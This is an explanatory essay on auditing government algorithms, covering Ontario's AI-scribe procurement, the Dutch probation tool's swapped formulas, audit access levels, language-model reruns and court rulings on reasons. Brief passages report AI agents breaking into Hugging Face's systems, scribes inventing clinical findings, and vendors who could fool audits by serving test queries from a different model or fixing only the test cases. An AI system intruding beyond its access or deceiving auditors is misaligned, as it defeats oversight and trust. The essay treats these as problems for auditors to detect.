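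In response to the findings, the state secretary for digitisation promised to work with the organisations on the shortcomings. The Netherlands Court of Audit called the responses of the police and the migration service particularly worrying because they seemed to conflict with that promise. The auditors did not want the government to stop using all its algorithms. After the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one that assessed applications for personal budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

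### Systems missing from the list

Other governments besides New South Wales have incomplete lists of their systems. In 2021 virtually none of the Dutch ministries had a complete list of their algorithms, and several officials said the audit was the first step towards one. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems in central government. Government organisations had not assessed the risks of about half of them, and few appeared in the public algorithm register. In 2026 the Australian Information Commissioner found that few agencies disclosed their use of automated decisions.

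A compliance auditor can make these findings easily, and they matter because a citizen can hardly contest an automated decision she doesn't know about. But the auditor should first check whether the agency had a duty to publish. The Dutch auditors warned that the government's online register of personal data processing looked complete but wasn't, and that no law required ministries to put everything in it.

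A register lists only what officials chose to declare, so the auditor needs to check it against another source. Payment records show what the agency bought, and network records show what its staff used. Ontario's auditors had network data from a security tool, which showed that 12,000 civil servants had visited about 400 AI-related websites between April and August 2025. The province had approved only one generative AI website, Microsoft Copilot Chat, and it accounted for only about 6 per cent of their use of generative AI websites. The data don't show how many of the visits related to government decisions, and some of the sites had nothing to do with work. But an auditor who asked only about Copilot Chat would have missed most of the generative AI use.

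### Ontario's score sheet

The same audit, which the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario published in May 2026, contains the clearest case for the second view. It concerns AI scribes, which record a conversation between a doctor and a patient and write the medical note. Ontario's health ministry started a programme to bring them to doctors, nurse practitioners and therapists. Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, approved 20 vendors from whom these clinicians could buy.

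The vendors first declared that they met certain requirements, such as having security controls. Supply Ontario then scored them out of 530 points, and a vendor needed 371 for approval.

| Criterion | Maximum points | Average of the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Data privacy and legal controls, apart from bias | 120 | 83 |
| Security controls | 93 | 55 |
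| Acceptance of the standard contract | 53 | 47 |
| Clinical format, such as note templates | 47 | 43 |
| Interface, training and pricing | 28 | 23 |
| Accuracy of the medical notes | 20 | 12 |
| Controls against bias | 10 | 6 |

Accuracy counted for 4 per cent of the score, and presence in Ontario, which included the location of the vendor's headquarters, for 30 per cent. A vendor could earn more than twice as many points by signing the standard contract without changes as by writing accurate notes. No criterion had a minimum score, so a vendor with no points for accuracy, security or bias could still reach 407, 36 more than the 371 it needed. A vendor with no points for presence in Ontario could reach 371 only with full marks on everything else.

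This calculation takes two subtractions and no knowledge of speech recognition, and an auditor could have done it before any vendor submitted a bid.

Supply Ontario had also tested the products by giving every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations. Medical professionals then compared the resulting notes with the recordings. All 20 approved vendors had produced inaccurate notes. Twelve systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine made things up, such as a referral for therapy or a statement that the doctor had found no masses when nobody had mentioned masses. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six did so in both.

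The evaluators marked the vendors down for these errors. On average the approved vendors lost 8 of the 20 points for accuracy, which is 1.5 per cent of the total score.

The notes may have made the products look better than they were. The vendors received the recordings, generated the notes without the evaluators watching, and submitted them with a signed statement that nobody had edited them. A vendor could have run each recording ten times and submitted the best result. Two recordings are too few to estimate how often a scribe makes mistakes in a real surgery, but they showed that every approved product can make them.

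Supply Ontario also approved vendors that had not submitted security and privacy documents, relying on their declarations that they had them. Eleven of the 20 vendors submitted no outside audit report or certificate on their security, and five submitted no assessment of threats and privacy risks. When vendors did send an auditor's report on their controls, the evaluators checked whether it arrived on time and noted any exceptions, but did not check whether it covered the risks of AI. Vendors had to describe their precautions against bias but did not have to supply test results.

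Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores in future and to consider live demonstrations. It rejected the recommendation to give accuracy, security and bias more weight, arguing that the mandatory requirements and scored criteria together already gave them enough. That argument is hard to reconcile with the results, because all 20 approved products got something wrong and the mandatory stage consisted of the vendors' own declarations.

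The auditors did not have to run any of the scribes, because the evaluators' comments in Supply Ontario's own files contained evidence that the notes were inaccurate. If nobody had tested the products, the auditors could still have criticised the score sheet, but they couldn't have said that the notes were wrong. The second view works best when the agency has done some real testing and then ignored the results.

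The ministry likewise failed to address gaps in the tests of its facial recognition system. The vendor itself had called its test group of 214 people "too small". A later test of the system's defences against fake faces covered only people aged 18 to 30 and 51 to 70.

### When the file is complete

The main objection to this view is that an agency can have perfect paperwork and a faulty system. DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, could truthfully have recorded that it passed its 2019 check for direct discrimination, even though its selections were lopsided. Published checklists may make this worse. The British office says its catalogue should help public bodies "avoid surprises at audit", but a body that knows the questions can also write documents to fit them.

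Auditors reply that they can test a control, not just read about it. Suppose the housing office's rules say that every change to the program needs a test and a signature. An auditor who starts from the folder of signed approvals will find only changes that someone approved. She should instead take the list of changes from the system's log, pick some at random, and look for a test report and a signature dated before each change took effect. The sampling arithmetic is the same as for decisions, so 59 randomly chosen changes that all have both would again support the claim that the failure rate is below 5 per cent.

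She can test access rights by comparing the list of active accounts with the personnel department's list of people who have left. For monitoring, she can ask when it last raised an alarm and what staff did about it. If there has never been an alarm, she can have staff feed a batch of deliberately wrong claims into a copy of the system and see whether anyone notices. A vendor's test is easy to repeat in front of her with new material, which is why the Ontario auditors recommended live demonstrations. She can also check dates, because a risk assessment written a week after she announced her visit did not inform the decision to launch.

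All of this takes time and depends on somebody having kept records. In *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025) applied a different checklist, from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, to a program that recognises emotions in faces. They found the checklist useful for organising the work but cumbersome and slow. The program's code was entirely public, but its development team had disbanded, so they had to rely on the surviving documents and on former developers who were willing to answer questions. A public body that still uses a system after its makers have gone may be in the same position.

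Privacy law can prevent an agency from keeping the data that auditors need. In the Dutch trial, the owner of one of the three algorithms did not store the data after each run because of privacy rules, so the auditors couldn't check whether the algorithm had treated people fairly. They said that independent auditors wanted the privacy law amended for complex algorithms. Until that happens, an agency could have its own internal auditors test a sample before it deletes the data, and keep the results.

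Testing whether a control works as designed won't reveal that the design is wrong. Supply Ontario followed its score sheet, and a sample of its scoring forms might have shown no departures from procedure. The auditor therefore has to think of an error that would matter, such as a wrong drug in a medical note, and ask which step would have stopped it. In Ontario, no step in the approval process would have done so. This question takes some knowledge of the work and a little imagination, but no modelling skill. It helps less with mistakes inside the calculation, like those in the Dutch probation service's risk algorithm, because an auditor who has only the agency's documents may never see the formula.

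## Third view: recompute the output from the code and data

The Dutch probation service used a published formula to predict whether people would reoffend. Its software calculated something else, and the service didn't notice for seven years. Supporters of the third view think a supervisor can reliably find a fault like this only by obtaining the code and data, recomputing the output and comparing it with the recorded one.

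Auditors already recalculate a village hall's grant from the published rates. Supporters of the third view want them to do the same with risk scores, because other evidence reveals little about the calculation. A signed test report shows that someone ran a test, and a sample of decisions shows how many turned out wrong. But an auditor who sees a risk of 44 per cent in a file can't tell by looking whether the program should have produced 55 per cent.

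### What testing from outside can miss

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes the general case that auditors need more than black-box access and sorts access into four kinds. With black-box access, an auditor can only enter inputs and look at outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability a language model gave to each word. White-box access lets the auditor inspect and alter the whole model, including its weights. Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model: source code, documentation, training data, the developers' chosen settings and their test results.

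An auditor with black-box access can try only some of the possible inputs, and she can't see the system's individual steps. If the housing office's software first discards incomplete claims and then scores the rest, she can't easily tell which step went wrong for a particular tenant. Developers who know her test cases can also correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault.

Casper and colleagues wrote mainly about the large models of private AI companies. They want white-box access partly for techniques few audit offices could use, such as searching a model's weights for clues to inputs that make it fail. Government auditors will probably get more from outside-the-box access, which lets them see what the agency meant the program to do and what its programmers actually wrote.

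*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access because it gives evidence about the system itself, whereas documents may describe a different one. Each stronger form of access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system and so recompute its outputs.

### Seven years of wrong scores

When a Dutch prosecutor or court asks for advice on a suspect or offender, a probation officer has to fill in OXREC, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool. She enters thirteen facts about the person, including age, sex, length of detention, income and drug use. The program estimates the chance that the person will reoffend within one or two years, for any offence ("general reoffending") and for violent offences. For general reoffending, it labels a risk below 30 per cent low, one from 30 to 50 per cent medium, and anything above that high.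 The officer then gives her own judgement, and the score goes into her report. The service used OXREC more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024.

For *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms", 2026), the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security examined the service's algorithms between January and October 2025. Its inspectors read the scientific papers behind OXREC, the source code, and the functional design, which sets out what the software should do. They also went through the version control system, where programmers record their changes. They found three faults, all present since the service started using the tool in 2018.

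OXREC has one formula for people in prison and another for everyone else, and the software swapped them. Prisoners reoffend more often, so the swap overestimated the risk for people outside prison and underestimated it for prisoners. When predicting general reoffending, the software also gave drug problems a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571, which made the predicted risk too low for people with drug problems.

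The remaining fault was that the software treated anyone detained for less than six months as not detained. This would have given them the wrong formula, but because of the swap they got the right one. Repairing only the swap would therefore have introduced an error in their cases.

*Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation* (Fazel, Wolf and colleagues, 2019) gives both formulas, so anyone can work out how much the swap matters. The program multiplies each fact by its weight, then adds the results and a small fixed adjustment to get a total, B. The predicted risk is 1 − S^exp(k × B), where S and k are fixed numbers that differ between the two formulas. For general reoffending within two years, S is 0.4450 for prisoners and 0.5612 for others. If B is zero, exp(k × B) equals 1 and the risk is 1 − S, which is 55.5 per cent by the prisoners' formula and 43.9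 per cent by the other. The swap therefore gave a person on probation with that total the label "high" instead of "medium".

The wrong drug weight causes a smaller error. Even with the right formula, it would give a prisoner with a drug problem a risk of 53.7 per cent instead of 55.5 per cent, and no officer would spot that by eye.

### What the simulation measured

To estimate the combined effect, the inspectors ran a simulation, described in Appendix B of their report. They listed every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million. For each one they calculated the risk twice, once correctly and once as the probation service's software did it, and compared the results.

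| Result of the faulty version | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Right risk category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Share of combinations with the risk too low | 75% | 58% |
| Average underestimate | 4.9 points | 1 point |
| Average overestimate | 6.2 points | 0.8 points |

The swap matters less for violent reoffending because prisoners and others differ less in how often they commit it.

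These are percentages of combinations, not of people. The inspectors describe no step that weights the combinations by how often they occur, so a woman with a high income and two years in prison counts as much as a far more common profile. But the figures were soon reported as shares of real cases. DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reported that the system "gets it wrong 20% of the time" and that its most serious error was to underestimate the risk.

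The picture may be quite different with real cases. Fazel and colleagues had data on 15,401 Dutch offenders from 2011 and 2012. The swap would have made the risks too high for the 6,329 who were not prisoners and too low for the 1,962 who had spent six months or more in prison. The 6,938 with shorter sentences would have got the right formula by accident. If the caseload since 2018 looked anything like this, the swap overstated the risk about three times as often as it understated it. The service had been collecting OXREC answers, so someone could probably have settled the question by running the correct formulas on them.

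An auditor who recomputes a result also has to decide what to compare it with. The original OXREC also used migration background and severe mental illness. The Dutch version leaves out migration background to avoid discrimination, and severe mental illness because the Dutch data did not cover it. The program therefore gives everyone 30.75 per cent of the weight for a migration background, which was the share of migrants among the Swedish prisoners in the original data, and assumes that nobody has a severe mental illness. Fazel and colleagues built these choices into the Dutch formulas they published. The inspectors compared the software with a version that included both facts, so their 21 per cent of wrong categories includes both programming errors and the effects of deliberate choices. Separate figures for the two would have been useful.

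### A correct calculation of a doubtful formula

Correct software would not have made OXREC a good predictor. Its weights come from data on 37,100 Swedish prisoners held between 2001 and 2009, and the probation service applied them to Dutch people in 2025, some of whom had not been convicted. The Dutch definitions also differed from the Swedish ones for 11 of the 13 facts. For example, the Swedish definition of employment required at least four hours of paid work a month, while the Dutch one also counted volunteering and looking after one's children.

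Researchers usually judge such a tool by its area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen person who reoffended a higher score than a randomly chosen person who didn't. Tossing a coin would achieve 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. The inspectorate puts OXREC's AUC at 0.75 in Sweden and 0.68 in the Netherlands, so it ranks about 68 of 100 such pairs correctly in the Netherlands, compared with 75 in Sweden. Fazel and colleagues, who give 0.76 for Sweden, suggest that the changed definitions may have contributed to the fall.

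They also found that the tool predicted far too many offences in the Netherlands, where people reoffend less. They corrected this by adjusting the formulas as a whole, and judged new weights for the individual facts unnecessary because the predicted numbers then matched the actual ones. The inspectors disagree, arguing that the weights depend on one another and on the definitions, and want the service to retrain the tool regularly. Their argument seems stronger for individuals than for the group, since the predicted total can be right even if the tool overestimates the risk for some people and underestimates it for others.

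Measuring the AUC again would probably not have revealed the swapped formulas. For people outside prison, both formulas convert the same total into a percentage, and in both a higher total gives a higher percentage. The swap therefore changes everyone's percentage but not their ranking, and the AUC measures only the ranking. A supervisor who compared the predicted number of reoffenders with the actual number would have had a better chance of finding the error, but she would have had to wait up to two years to see who reoffended, whereas recalculating a score takes a few minutes.

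### Nobody had to break into anything

Secrecy did not prevent the inspectors from recomputing the scores, because the formulas and weights were in scientific journals, the probation officer's answers were in the service's own system, and the resulting percentage was in her report. In the 2011–12 sample, more than half the people belonged to a group that the swap affected. If the real caseload was similar, five cases picked at random would have had about a 98 per cent chance of including at least one wrong score. A spreadsheet would have been enough to detect the error, though the inspectors needed the code to find out what had caused it and when it began.

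In 2020 a professor, Gijs van Dijck, warned that OXREC's use of neighbourhood scores could lead to ethnic profiling, and a member of parliament questioned the minister about it. Both were discussing the published formula, which the software wasn't running. The inspectors found references to OXREC's estimates in 97 published court rulings.

The inspectors also found that the service had too few software tests to catch the faults. An auditor using a checklist could have reported the lack of tests, but would not have known whether the software had any faults. Recalculation can also clear a system. The inspectors checked three other tools, which predict reoffending by male sex offenders, and found no programming faults in them.

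Nobody knows whether the faults changed anyone's punishment. The inspectors did not study how much the scores affected the advice the service gave, or how prosecutors and courts weighed that advice. In the government's reply to the report, the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the state secretary wrote that nobody can reconstruct an officer's judgement afterwards. In March, the lower house of parliament published written answers (Tweede Kamer, 2026) in which a new state secretary said that there were no known cases of people who had demonstrably and wrongly received heavier sentences because of an algorithm. This is weak reassurance if nobody can do the reconstruction needed to prove such a case. The probation service's director told Dutch television that she could not rule out wrong releases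 or longer sentences, but thought them very unlikely.

The service corrected the swap in the autumn of 2025 and stopped using OXREC on 12 February 2026. It wants to start again after a full check of the software.

### What extra access buys

Access is hard to get, so auditors should know when they need it. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied the auditors' access to the audited model, number of queries and size.

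When the networks estimated how differently a model treated two groups, seeing inside the model reduced their error by only 0.01 to 0.03. Making more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, if the network was large enough to use them. This makes sense because the difference between groups is a difference in the model's outputs. The result supports using outcome tests for the kind of comparison that exposed the Dutch student finance agency.

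But when a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's output for another, similar input, networks that saw only the final answer had an AUC of about 0.5, no better than chance, however many queries they made. They improved when they could see the model's raw scores and inner layers. Goyal and colleagues used small models with five inputs and artificial data, so the exact figures won't carry over to a benefits system. A vendor could still cheat in the same way, by running the auditor's test cases through something other than the model it sold.

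More access doesn't always help. Networks trained to detect one kind of lie in a language model's replies reached an average AUC of 0.99 on that kind but only 0.67 on new kinds, and giving them access to more of the model made them worse at detecting some kinds of lie.

### Rerunning a learned model

OXREC's formula fits on a page, but the housing office's score of 0.83 may come from a model with millions of weights, too many to type into a spreadsheet. The auditor can still rerun the model if the office has saved the model, the program that prepares its data, and the tenant's data as they were on the day of the score. If the tenant has since moved house and the office has kept only her current record, a rerun may give 0.61, and nobody will know whether the new address or a change to the model caused the difference.

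Rounding differences between computers can alter the last decimals, so the auditor should decide beforehand how large a difference matters. The office suspends payment above 0.8, so a shift of 0.01 would not affect a tenant who scored 0.83 but could reverse the decision for one who scored 0.805.

A successful rerun shows that the recorded score came from that model, but not that the model was trained on the 10,000 old claims, as the office says it was. To check that, the auditor has to train the model again, which requires the training data, the training program, and all the settings. Casper and colleagues point out that developers may spend weeks or months finding the right settings when they fine-tune a model (train an existing model further for a particular task). An auditor who has to guess the settings may never get a comparable result.

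Even with all of this, the new model may differ from the office's, because training involves random choices, such as the order in which the software sees the claims. To see how much these choices affect the score, the auditor can train the model ten times with different random choices and score the same tenant each time. If the scores run from 0.81 to 0.85, the office's 0.83 is a fair product of its data and method. If they run from 0.55 to 0.90, the tenant lost her allowance partly by chance. The office could easily have missed this, since all ten models might be equally accurate overall.

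### Rerunning a language model

The grants officer who asked a language model whether a project fitted the minister's priorities got the answer "No". To repeat the exercise, the auditor needs everything the model received, including the officer's question, the project description, any documents the system looked up, and the standing instructions that the agency or vendor adds without the officer seeing them. She also needs the exact version of the model, the settings that control its randomness, and the original answer word for word. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to keep logs, but most of its requirements won't apply to existing government systems such as OXREC until August 2030.

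Even if the agency has kept everything, the auditor may get a different answer because the software chooses words partly at random. She can often turn this off so that the software always picks the most likely word. But tiny rounding differences can still change which word it picks when two are almost equally likely, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

One rerun therefore proves little, so she should do perhaps fifty and count the answers. If 49 are "No", the recorded answer was typical. If 27 are "No", the agency turned down the project on close to a coin toss, which is worth reporting whatever the law says about the minister's priorities. If none are "No", she can use the arithmetic for clean samples to say with 95 per cent confidence that the model answers "No" to this prompt less than about 6 per cent of the time. She should then suspect that the officer used a different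 prompt or version, or kept asking until he got the answer he wanted.

Brand and colleagues observe that audit offices developed their current standards without AI in mind, and they call for specific guidelines on auditing language models. A good start would be a rule on how many times an auditor needs to rerun the model and how many of those runs must agree with the recorded answer.

### Proving which model ran

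All of this assumes that the vendor will hand over the model, or at least let the auditor run it. If it won't, the auditor can use cryptography to check the computation without seeing the weights. Kroll and colleagues relied on such methods to argue that an agency need not disclose its code.

Before the agency starts using the model, the vendor uses a standard procedure to compute a fingerprint of the model file, which is a short string of characters. Changing a single weight produces a different fingerprint, and nobody can recover the weights from the fingerprint. The vendor gives the fingerprint to the auditor, and after that it can't secretly replace the model.

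Each time the model scores a claim, the vendor's computer produces a proof, a small file showing that the score came from running the fingerprinted model on that claim. To make the proof, the computer writes out the calculation as a long list of additions and multiplications. It then converts the list into equations between polynomials, which are expressions such as 3x² + 2x. The equations hold only if every step is correct. Two different polynomials of this kind have the same value at relatively few points, so the auditor's software can check the equations at a few random points. A vendor who cheated in even one step would almost certainly fail this check. In the version called a zero-knowledge proof, the computer also disguises the numbers, so the auditor learns nothing about the weights beyond what the score reveals.

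With a language model, the vendor also has to fix the random numbers in advance. Otherwise the vendor could run the model twenty times, pick the answer it preferred, and prove only that the model produced that one.

Producing the proof takes far more computing than producing the answer. That is manageable for a formula like OXREC or a modest scoring model, but difficult for a large language model that reads thousands of files a day. The proof methods also work with whole numbers, so engineers usually have to convert the model first, which can change some of its answers. An alternative that needs less computing is a secure chip that signs a statement of which program it ran, but the auditor then has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

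Even a perfect proof verifies only the computation, not the accuracy of the tenant's data or the quality of the model. If the probation service had attached such a proof to every OXREC score since 2018, every proof would have been valid, because the computer did run the program with the swapped formulas. Someone still has to compare the fingerprinted program with the formula the agency meant to use.

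### Cost, secrecy and suppliers

The cost of these checks depends mostly on the system, though critics say that audit offices can't afford them. Recalculating a few OXREC scores takes an afternoon, and rerunning stored claims through the housing office's model takes little computing. Retraining the model costs more, so the auditor might do that only when a great deal depends on the score. No audit office can retrain large commercial language models, so for those she has to rely on reruns and outcome tests.

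Vendors mostly object that their models are trade secrets. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), competition is making AI companies more secretive, which makes black-box audits more attractive. Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues quote this claim and call it unsubstantiated. Testing inputs and outputs would have worked quite well for OXREC, though, because the correct formula was public and an inspector could have compared its results with the program's. It works much less well when nobody outside the company knows what the program is supposed to calculate.

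Other industries already let inspectors see secrets. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries who visit nuclear sites. Casper and colleagues propose that AI auditors could work in a secure room at the developer's offices. Auditors could also try out their tests on a mock version of the model, then run them remotely on the real one without being able to copy it. Confidentiality clauses could bind them, as they do financial auditors. Casper and colleagues add that a company's own staff may be a greater risk than auditors, since competitors regularly try to hire them.

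The terms of such a visit affect how much auditors can check. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices conducting the only external investigation. Goyal and colleagues report that they had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI remove any non-public information from their report. An audit office with a statutory right of inspection should be able to get better terms, provided the agency wrote the same right into its contract with the supplier.

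Suppliers also change their models. An agency that sends the same prompt to an online language model in March and again in May could get answers from two different versions. Once the supplier retires the older version, nobody outside the company can rerun it. The agency can protect itself by requiring the supplier to name the exact version, announce changes, and keep old versions available until the time for appeals and audits has passed. It can also choose a model with downloadable weights and keep its own copy.

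If the agency has done neither, the auditor can report that nobody can re-perform the decision, but not that the output was wrong. The applicant's case then depends on whether the agency can justify the refusal without the output.

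## Fourth view: allow only decisions whose reasons can be stated

Supporters of the fourth view would have demanded that justification at the start, because a public body owes people reasons for what it does to them. In their view, if nobody at the housing office can say why it stopped a tenant's allowance, the decision was defective before any audit, and the tenant can show this without a sample, test report or copy of the model. They think the office should switch to a program whose results its staff can justify, or do the work without one.

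### What counts as a reason

A legal reason connects a fact about the person to a rule. "You moved out on 3 March, and the allowance ends when the tenant leaves" is a reason because the tenant can dispute the date and a judge can look up the rule. "Your claim scored 0.83" is not a reason because it contains nothing that either of them can check.

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights includes the duty to give reasons in the right to good administration. This duty binds the EU's own institutions, and many countries, including the Netherlands, impose a similar one on their authorities. English law has no general duty to give reasons, though many statutes require them for particular decisions.

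The Advisory Division of the Dutch Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, has applied the duty to self-learning systems. Its opinion appears in The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), a judgment on a fraud-detection system. The advisers wrote that the user of a self-learning system doesn't understand why it finds a link between two things, so an authority that bases its actions even partly on such a system is "unable to properly justify its actions".

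An auditor can check this without any modelling skill. She picks a decision and asks the responsible official to explain it in a few sentences without mentioning the program's output. Then she looks for the facts he cited in the file and the rule he cited in the statute. If both are there, the program only drew attention to the case. If the official can only repeat the program's score, the auditor has found a decision without a reason.

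The auditor has shown that the office broke its duty to the tenant, but not that it owes her the money. She may have been ineligible all along, and in many countries the authority can make the decision again with proper reasons.

### Models that people can read

Going back to paper would be an expensive way to get reasons. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, proposes the cheaper option of using models that people can read. She opposes the common alternative of keeping an opaque model and adding a second program to explain it. The explanation can't match the original model in every case, because if it did, nobody would need the original model.

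Rudin's main example is a model that predicts whether a person in Broward County, Florida, will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On the Florida data it was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial product that uses more than 130 factors and that American courts widely use in bail and parole decisions.

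No official made up these rules. A program called CORELS searched through possible lists of rules and gave each list a penalty:

penalty = share of past cases the list gets wrong + λ × number of rules

It then chose the list with the lowest penalty. The analyst sets λ, the amount of accuracy they will give up to shorten the list by one rule. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is included only if it cuts the share of errors by at least one percentage point.

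A short list also reduces the chance of clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1 per cent of the answers they enter, the chance of at least one mistake in a person's file is 73 per cent with 130 answers (1 − 0.99^130) and 3 per cent with three.

Rudin rejects the common belief that a readable model must be less accurate, at least for data that fit in a table of meaningful facts, such as age, income and number of earlier claims. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms Rudin's team tried differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on the same data. The team improved performance much more by reading the model, noticing errors in the data and correcting them.

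However, experts designed COMPAS by hand, so matching it with a three-rule list doesn't show that such a list can match the best machine learning. Rudin also cites better evidence from studies in which readable models predicted reoffending about as well as standard machine-learning tools, but these studies cover only one task. Rudin accepts that complex networks perform much better on images, and nobody has a three-rule list that can replace a language model that reads grant applications.

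Rudin suggests two possible laws. One would ban opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. The other, weaker law would only require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task.

Auditors can apply the weaker rule without waiting for a legislature. The housing office could fit a short rule list to its 10,000 old claims and test both models on 1,000 claims not used to build either. If the opaque model gets 860 right and the list gets 855, the office has given up its ability to state reasons in exchange for five more correct results per 1,000 claims. If the list gets only 700 right, the office has a serious argument for the opaque model. Many agencies will probably have no such comparison. Rudin and a co-author complain in *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) that most people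 who use machine learning never try to build a readable model.

A readable model can still be unlawful. The first Florida rule depends on being young and male, and a housing office that suspended allowances on that ground would probably be breaking discrimination law. A lawyer would notice this within seconds, whereas the same pattern could go unnoticed in a neural network for years. But readable rules help only if someone checks them. DUO's three criteria for checking Dutch students were public from 2012, and the investigators found no sign that anyone had warned the agency about them. The Dutch probation service's formula was in a scientific journal, but its software calculated something else.

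### What courts have required

Judges have moved toward the fourth view without adopting it. In the Dutch case, a law in force since 2014 let municipalities, the tax authority and benefit agencies pool their data on residents in a system called SyRI. The law listed 17 categories of data, and The Hague District Court found it hard to imagine any personal data that the list left out.

The system gave points for each risk indicator, with more points for less likely ones, and flagged anyone above a cut-off as a possible hit. Analysts at an inspectorate then decided whom to report as worth investigating. The agencies could use a risk report for up to 20 months, and no rule required anyone to tell the person concerned.

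Civil rights groups sued. The State told the court that SyRI was only a "simple decision tree", but it refused to disclose the indicators or the model because fraudsters could then adjust their behaviour. The judges said they could not verify this description. In February 2020 they ruled that the legislation violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, because the use of SyRI was not transparent or verifiable enough. They also found that the law did too little to limit the data to what each project needed. The provisions on SyRI lost their binding effect.

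The court objected to this system's combination of a huge amount of data with a method that no outsider could examine. It did not order the State to publish the model, and it said that authorities may in principle use risk profiles when deciding whom to inspect.

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled on a case involving a private company, but under privacy law that also binds public bodies. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract after Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment firm, had rated the customer's credit standing by computer. The customer wanted to know how the rating was made. The court's central holding was that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

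The firm therefore has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can see which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because few people could understand it. It may be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result. For example, the housing office could tell a tenant that she would have kept her allowance if she had changed address one time fewer. According to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025), a firm that believes the information includes a trade secret must turn to an authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

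The right covers only automated decisions, but these may include some that an official approves. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court treated the score itself as the decision when the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. The same reasoning may apply to a housing office whose staff follow the score almost every time.

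The Spanish case concerned a discount on electricity bills for poorer households. The applicant's electricity company enters the household's details into BOSCO, a government program that compares them with the conditions in a decree. Under the ministerial order, the program returns one of three results: the applicant meets the requirements, the applicant does not meet them, or the program could not carry out the check.

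The Fundación Ciudadana Civio, a Spanish transparency organisation, asked for the technical documents in 2018. The national transparency council granted it the specification and the test results but not the source code. Two courts upheld the refusal, citing intellectual property and security. A ministry IT official had reported that attackers could study the code for unknown flaws and use them to access tax and social security records.

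The second of those courts made the strongest legal argument for ignoring the software. It held that BOSCO was only a tool within a procedure, and that whether a refusal was legal depended on the refusal itself. People who prefer to test outcomes would agree. But in September 2025, Spain's supreme court, the Tribunal Supremo, overturned the refusal to release the code and gave Civio the right to it in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025). According to OBSERVACOM's *Spanish Supreme Court recognizes the right to access the source code*, the judges held that the State can't use intellectual property to prevent public scrutiny.

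At the hearing, Civio asked for at least the part of the code that makes the decision, so that it could compare the conditions in the program with those in the law. An auditor checking legality needs the same few lines, and a right of inspection should let her get them without seven years of litigation.

In all these cases, someone kept a method secret. The State described SyRI as a decision tree, and BOSCO applied conditions from a decree. No judge had to decide whether an authority may act on a model that its own engineers can't explain. The closest statement came from the Council of State's advisers, and it was advice, not a ruling. So the fourth view is well supported against secrecy, but applying it to systems that are opaque because they are complex relies on an argument from the duty to give reasons. That argument seems good, but an auditor shouldn't present it as settled law.

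### What the AI Act gives supervisors

The EU's AI Act puts part of this into general rules for "high-risk" systems, such as AI that authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits or to predict whether someone will reoffend. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the latest amendments marked, shows what supervisors can expect to find.

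Before a high-risk system goes into use, its provider must document how the system works and how the provider tested it. The system must record events automatically. The public body that uses it must appoint competent overseers who can override or stop it. A person significantly affected by a decision can ask the body for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

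These rules leave gaps that matter to an auditor. The Act requires the public body to keep the logs for at least six months, so an auditor who arrives a year after a decision may find nothing unless another law sets a longer period. It requires the system to be clear enough for users to interpret its output, which is less than Rudin wants. It also doesn't cover programs that only carry out rules written by people, so it may not apply to a system like BOSCO.

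The Act's provision on access for authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, does not clearly help audit offices either. Since the 2026 amendment, these authorities must send their requests to the national regulator that enforces the Act. The regulator must obtain the documents from the provider or the public body where necessary. The authorities keep any direct powers they have under other laws. An audit office will usually do better to rely on its own statutory right of inspection.

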